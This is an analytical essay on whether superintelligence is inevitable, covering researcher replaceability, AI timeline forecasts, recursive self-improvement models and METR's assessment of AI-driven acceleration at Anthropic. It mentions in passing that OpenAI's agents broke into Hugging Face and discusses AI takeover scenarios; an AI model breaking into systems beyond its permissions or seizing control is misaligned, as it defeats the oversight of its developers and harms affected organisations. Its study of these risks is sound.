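Suleyman himself doesn't act as though superintelligence were inevitable. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) announced Microsoft's superintelligence team but rejected talk of a race, and warned of a "collective action problem" in which less safe systems could develop faster. On November 30, 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it," according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning an AI means making it reliably act as people intend. His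 advice makes sense only if developers can choose not to build, at least if they choose together. In the book, he admits that the "we" people call on to fix technology's problems can't yet act as a group, and he proposes building one that can.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals can make the argument too. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is dangerous might still take a job building it, reasoning that somebody else would otherwise fill the post. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is to hasten automation or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence."

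This is sometimes correct as a claim about consequences. If a sold-out concert has a waiting list, a ticket holder who stays home in protest doesn't leave an empty seat. The reasoning is sound when someone equally good fully replaces the person who refuses, the work isn't delayed, and the refusal doesn't influence anyone else.

A researcher who leaves the field is often only partly replaced. Drago argues that few people meaningfully advance the frontier of AI, and notes that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, then another half billion when he refused. Meta probably wouldn't have offered so much if the next-best candidate were nearly as useful. It could instead hire from OpenAI, but that would leave OpenAI with a vacancy. The field stays one researcher short until somebody new joins it, and the newcomer will usually be less skilled than the person who left.

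The loss can still be tiny. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and one researcher does a thousandth of the work. If that researcher left and nobody filled the post, the work would finish about a day late. With a replacement who was 95% as good, the delay would be a little over an hour. For someone who does a hundredth of the work, the same replacement would mean a delay of about half a day. A hundred people leaving would cause a longer delay, especially since good replacements would start to run out.

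Companies can also argue that if they stopped, a rival would do the work instead. If one frontier developer closed, the others would hire its staff, win its customers and buy its chips. They would replace much of its work, though recovering any methods it had kept secret would take longer. All nine developers can make this argument, but if all nine stopped, any company that took over would be further behind.

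A refusal can also influence other people. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, describes days of upheaval in the industry. Within the week Amodei had outlined a plan to slow AI development, Altman had hinted at a joint effort among the companies, and Microsoft had published a code of conduct. These responses can't all be credited to one resignation, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Suleyman told Herrera that the heads of the companies had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years. Still, if Anthropic hired someone to continue Coxon's research, that would not undo any effect the warning had on other people.

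## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and what they assume

The first two premises of the argument for inevitability are that developers can obtain everything they need to build superintelligence, and that they will keep working until they have built it unless someone intervenes. Forecasters test both premises by estimating when superintelligence would arrive if nobody intervened.

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In November 2026, its forecasters concluded that AI would probably be able to take over the work of AI researchers during 2027. Half a year earlier, a much larger panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for a milestone that sounds similar. The gap is partly because the two groups were predicting different things and making different assumptions.

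### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover but rarely worked through how it would unfold. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down to make AI safer. Somebody builds superintelligence in both, so the scenario doesn't cover what would happen if people decided not to build it.

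Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians (the dates by which they put the chance at 50%) were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it had moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026.

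*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with what had happened. On the measures Lifland and Kokotajlo could quantify, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 65%, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slower growth they expected in compute and staff, they moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

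The average combines results that differ widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Progress on METR's time horizons was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the curve that *AI 2027*'s model should have produced or the one published by mistake.

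The most important missed prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of this speed-up for early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was only about the same as the scenario's starting figure. They were assessing their own predictions, but those predictions were at least specific enough to be proved wrong.

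### How the model turns trends into dates

The group's later forecasts come from a computer model of AI progress. It has three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. As well as writing the code, it needs "research taste", the judgment to choose promising questions, design experiments and interpret the results.
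- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to superintelligence, although "greatly exceeds" asks for more.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer triples its compute and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Each milestone arrives when effective compute crosses some threshold. As AI takes over more of the research, methods improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next milestone comes sooner. In August 2026, the modelers added the time it takes to train a new AI system with the improved methods, which made the fastest transitions less likely.

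The main difficulty is setting the thresholds. At first the group used METR's time horizons for the Automated Coder, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace every programmer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change and faster growth in time horizons moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

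Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold, of which they prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

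Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. It would move to May 2029 if today's uplift were 1.2, and to early 2030 if the doubling time were ten months instead of five. The evidence for today's uplift is poor. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

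Each forecaster combined the uplift method with time horizons and revenue (the third method), and then adjusted the result by judgment. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, on the condition that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
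| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and use the same model. They agree that full automation of coding could come very soon, and their earliest plausible dates are within five months of each other. They disagree about how long it might take if the trends falter, and the dates by which they are 90% confident it will have arrived are up to 40 years apart. Even Lifland, the most cautious, thought it would probably arrive by 2030.

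### The November 2026 update

In early November, METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI itself had caused most of the recent gain. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. When the group reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in its model, AI reached that pace in about April 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If METR is right, AI's acceleration of AI research is therefore about five months ahead of a scenario that had seemed too fast at the start of the year.

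All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown," and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, which assumes no further acceleration, and got July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while using the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

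The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company. The February date is especially doubtful. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Such a large surprise suggests a problem with the model or the new estimate. Keeping only the runs that match the estimate means relying on the model's most extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues came to no firm conclusion about why the model had failed. They were probably right to move their forecasts earlier, but the exact months deserve little confidence.

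In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the date greatly.

### What the larger surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). They answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, six months before METR's report.

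The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces.

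The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 on the same condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

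This milestone is easier to reach than superintelligence in one respect, since the AI has to outdo nine professionals out of ten rather than greatly exceed the best. It is harder to reach than a superhuman AI researcher in other respects, because the AI has to work in every office job, be on sale at a tolerable price and convince most of the panel. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its own data centers years before an AI met those conditions, so someone could consistently expect the researcher in 2027 and this milestone in the 2040s.

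The forecasts can't be reconciled this way for TED-AI, which would be at least as good as the top experts in nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues think there is a 35–65% chance of it before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the institute's milestone by 2039. Delays in bringing a product to market could explain a few years of that difference, but hardly a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups really disagree about how fast AI will improve outside AI research.

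*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely individual researchers differ.

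Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. This is reasonable, because otherwise the forecasts would partly reflect expectations about wars and pandemics. But people who quote "50% by 2047" usually leave the assumption out. It is also unclear whether a treaty against superintelligence would count as a disruption, and respondents may have interpreted this differently.

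| Forecast | Milestone | Assumption about a slowdown | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that affordable AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all office jobs | None stated, but the date assumes that it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
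| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major negative disruption to science | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | No major negative disruption to science | 2116 |

### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already underestimated the speed of AI progress on one short-term question. The institute asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

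Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18 months.

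Todd, who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also did badly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He was wrong partly because he guessed halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one.

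AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Experts were more optimistic in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

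Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics may also be underestimating it for AGI, so the panel's forecast of 2050 should probably be earlier. It is harder to say how much earlier, because Todd's scores come from one period of fast progress, and the largest misses were on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

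### Whether automated research would be enough

Economists and computer scientists who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate a lot of AI research, but they doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings are about progress toward automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI.

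An AI doing research can test a new training method on a computer in hours. Learning to run a hospital or negotiate a merger may require data that only years of practice in the world can provide, and better programming skills can't replace that data. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question. But METR's November report provides no evidence against AI stalling between the two milestones.

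The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar speed, slowed by regulation, habit and the need to learn from experience wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. In their view, people owe their power over the world mostly to their tools and institutions, and AI will be one of those tools.

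Later in 2025 they wrote an article with several members of the *AI 2027* team to work out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that today's AI is a normal technology, and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be normal if it arrived in the next few years. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such an AI is close.

The electricity comparison is a strong forecast about the economy, and it fits the absence of large economic effects so far. It is less relevant to whether somebody builds superintelligence, because a developer can use a model in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI needs slow, real-world experience to become good at many tasks matters more for premise 1. If this is true, developers can't yet get everything they need, however many chips they buy. But they could eventually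 gather the experience by deploying weaker systems widely, which they are already doing. The need for experience is therefore a good reason to expect superintelligence later than 2027, but gives little reason to think it will never arrive.

### What happens to the dates if people slow down

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the use of human feedback to train AI, gave one of the starkest warnings of November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If people took this advice and the takeover never came, the forecast would be what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, a prediction that fails because people act on it.

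Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they also want people to prevent it. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. This doesn't contradict their forecast, which assumes that nobody stops such a system from being built.

A panel of professional forecasters has estimated how likely this assumption is to fail. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the results of the panel, which Macroscopic Ventures commissioned from the Swift Centre. The panel put the chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, delays TED-AI by a year or more at 19%. Adding the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median dates for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

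A delay of a year or more would push almost any TED-AI due in 2027 into 2028 or later. If the 81% of cases without such a delay stayed on schedule, the AI Futures Project's 35–65% estimate for TED-AI before 2028 would fall to about 28–53%. Shorter delays would lower it a little more.

The panelists disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay caused by pacing would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how soon China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone and whether the two countries would reach a deal. They thought longer delays would need government action, which an AI-caused disaster would make more likely. Four put the chance that the US government forces a delay of at least a month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The four with lower estimates tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which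 would leave less time to pass a law.

The panel's 19% can't simply be used as P(halt) in the formula for the overall probability, because the panel estimated delays of up to two years, not the chance of a lasting halt. The AI Futures Project's forecasts correspond to P(built if no halt) for an early date. Even if that probability were 100%, superintelligence would only be the default outcome, because the forecasts don't estimate whether a halt could work.

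The forecasts affect how much time developers and governments have to reach an enforceable agreement. Premise 4, that they won't reach one in time, is much easier to believe if "in time" means before the end of 2027 than if it means before 2050. But a short pause could delay the deadline, and Oscar suggests that the panel may have underrated the possibility that this would give governments enough time to agree on a longer pause.

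## Whether AI can speed up its own development

How long developers and governments have to reach an agreement depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If this leads to better training methods, the next AI will be better at research and will find further improvements sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong, years of progress could happen in months, while treaties and laws would take as long to write as they do now.

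The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why "unquestionably" is too strong. Developers can find each idea only once, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Even with AI doing all the research, progress would slow if the problems got harder faster than the AI got better.

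### The growth model

Economists usually study the loop with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI's algorithms and C the compute available for running AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the research effort is A × C, because a company can get more AI work out of either better algorithms or more chips. Then:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β) × C^λ

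Here k is a constant, and λ measures the returns to research effort. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the progress. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms increase the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, but finding them uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by A^β.

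If C is fixed, growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If λ−β is 0.1, the growth rate rises by about 7% each time A doubles, because 2^0.1 is about 1.07. If λ−β is −0.1, the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, growth would be twice as fast in the first case and half as fast in the second. If the first doubling took five months, all ten would take about three years in the first case and almost six in the second. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so.

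In reality, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that compute, C, is growing about threefold a year. If λ is 0.5, tripling C raises the growth rate by 73%. With λ−β at −0.1, A would have to grow 243-fold before the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas cancelled out that gain. AI progress can therefore accelerate for years even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The sign of λ−β would matter most if the supply of chips stopped growing, because progress would then keep accelerating if λ were above β and gradually slow down if it were below.

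### Published estimates

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the improvement in AI that extra training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year.

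These estimates are rough, especially for recent years, because developers have released little data on training compute since 2024. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind a model, they credit chips with progress that came from better methods.

Fast progress doesn't by itself show that the loop can sustain itself, because developers have also been hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Whether it can depends on the return on research, λ/β, which is how many times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The return is above 1 when λ is above β. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated this return, assuming that AI had fully automated AI research.

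*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle. Both need a return above 1, because the tasks left to people would hold up everything else if only efficiency improved, and a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks, with less compute for each, if only capability did.

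Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). AI progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations based on these ranges. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mainly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about the speed of efficiency progress.

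Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so tripling research effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

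They compare this with reports from Anthropic's engineers, who by spring 2026 thought AI was making them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. Even if the engineers were right, that is a gain of only about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. On these figures the loop was too weak to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

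### Whether scarce compute breaks the loop

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company that added a million AI researchers would not get a proportional increase in chips. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips. But they might make up for the shortage by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models first.

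*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily compute can replace labor in AI research, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the paper looks at how far the companies shifted from staff to compute. If the resulting measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is above 1, compute and labor can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research.

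Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. But models were getting bigger, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed more compute each year. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

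If the low estimate is right, AI progress could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, and Eth and Davidson's study of past software progress also suggests it is false. So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

The data are too limited to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and they assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be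 wrong.

A shortage of compute could also hold back progress after researchers have found a new method. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly in larger training runs, AI that discovered them would still have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit.

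### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

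METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

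Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason. But as a result, readers can check some of the reasoning behind the 1.9 figure and have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The 80% figure matters more for recursive self-improvement, because a company could also double its pace by fixing old mistakes or copying a rival.

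METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it announced in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

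The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Catching up or taking off

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic has simply had the same speedup as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024, but show one of about the same size in late 2025.

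This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Epoch AI has confirmed the earlier jump, finding that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It attributes most of the current pace to AI, but its reasons are redacted. Progress over the next year should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should stay at the new speed, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would make it accelerate again.

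Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers could also test METR's finding. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for padded and barely useful code, is about 2.5 times. The company as a whole speeds up by less, because research also depends on compute. Even if researchers produced 2.8 times the output, research and development would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

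Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result and gets a much larger number. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, reasons in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on methods. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
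2. Finding methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments has not sped up, researchers' output must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor, for a total of perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12, though such self-reports tend to be too high. Kwa's figure for the same company about half a year earlier was 2.5. Kwa left out AI's help with reading, planning and analysis, and the models have improved since, but a fourfold rise in so short a time would still be extraordinary. Either AI became far more useful to researchers over the summer, or something else caused part of the acceleration that METR measured.

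### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from data that OpenAI published in November 2026, in a proposal to use pretraining loss to set limits on AI. The data give the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

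Reinforcement learning can't have caused this, because the loss is measured before that stage of training begins. But people may have done most of the work at an ordinary speed, with the results all showing up in the loss within a few months. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

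Broader measures of ability don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the chance to write more text before answering, a skill that loss doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scores 127 on capability and o3 scores 149, a difference due mostly to o3's reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The fall in loss is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply, but it can't show whether AI was responsible, and a sevenfold speed-up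 in loss doesn't mean that capability is improving seven times as fast.

### Whether models can invent new methods

If AI is driving the acceleration, it should be able to improve how AI is trained. It clearly can on some narrow problems. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

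Coming up with a new method is harder. In an early success that Whitfill and Wu mention, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more recent tests by the developers, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

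*Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with those of human researchers. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts to have AI carry out research on its own and found weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

Four attempts are too few to represent a whole field, and AI's judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

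METR's finding doesn't require AI to be inventive, because a company can speed up a great deal by having AI write code and run experiments for people who supply the ideas. But this speed-up may run out. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so A would double once and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate at tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, while improving more slowly at everything else. That would be recursive self-improvement without superintelligence, at least for a while.

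METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. AI's weaknesses as a researcher are a good reason to doubt that extrapolation, but even if the loop got no stronger, it would leave less time for diplomacy. If progress were twice as fast as before, AI would advance as much during a two-year negotiation as it used to in four years. If λ is below β, as it may well be, how long that pace lasts will depend on how many more chips developers can get.

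## Money, chips and electricity as limits on progress

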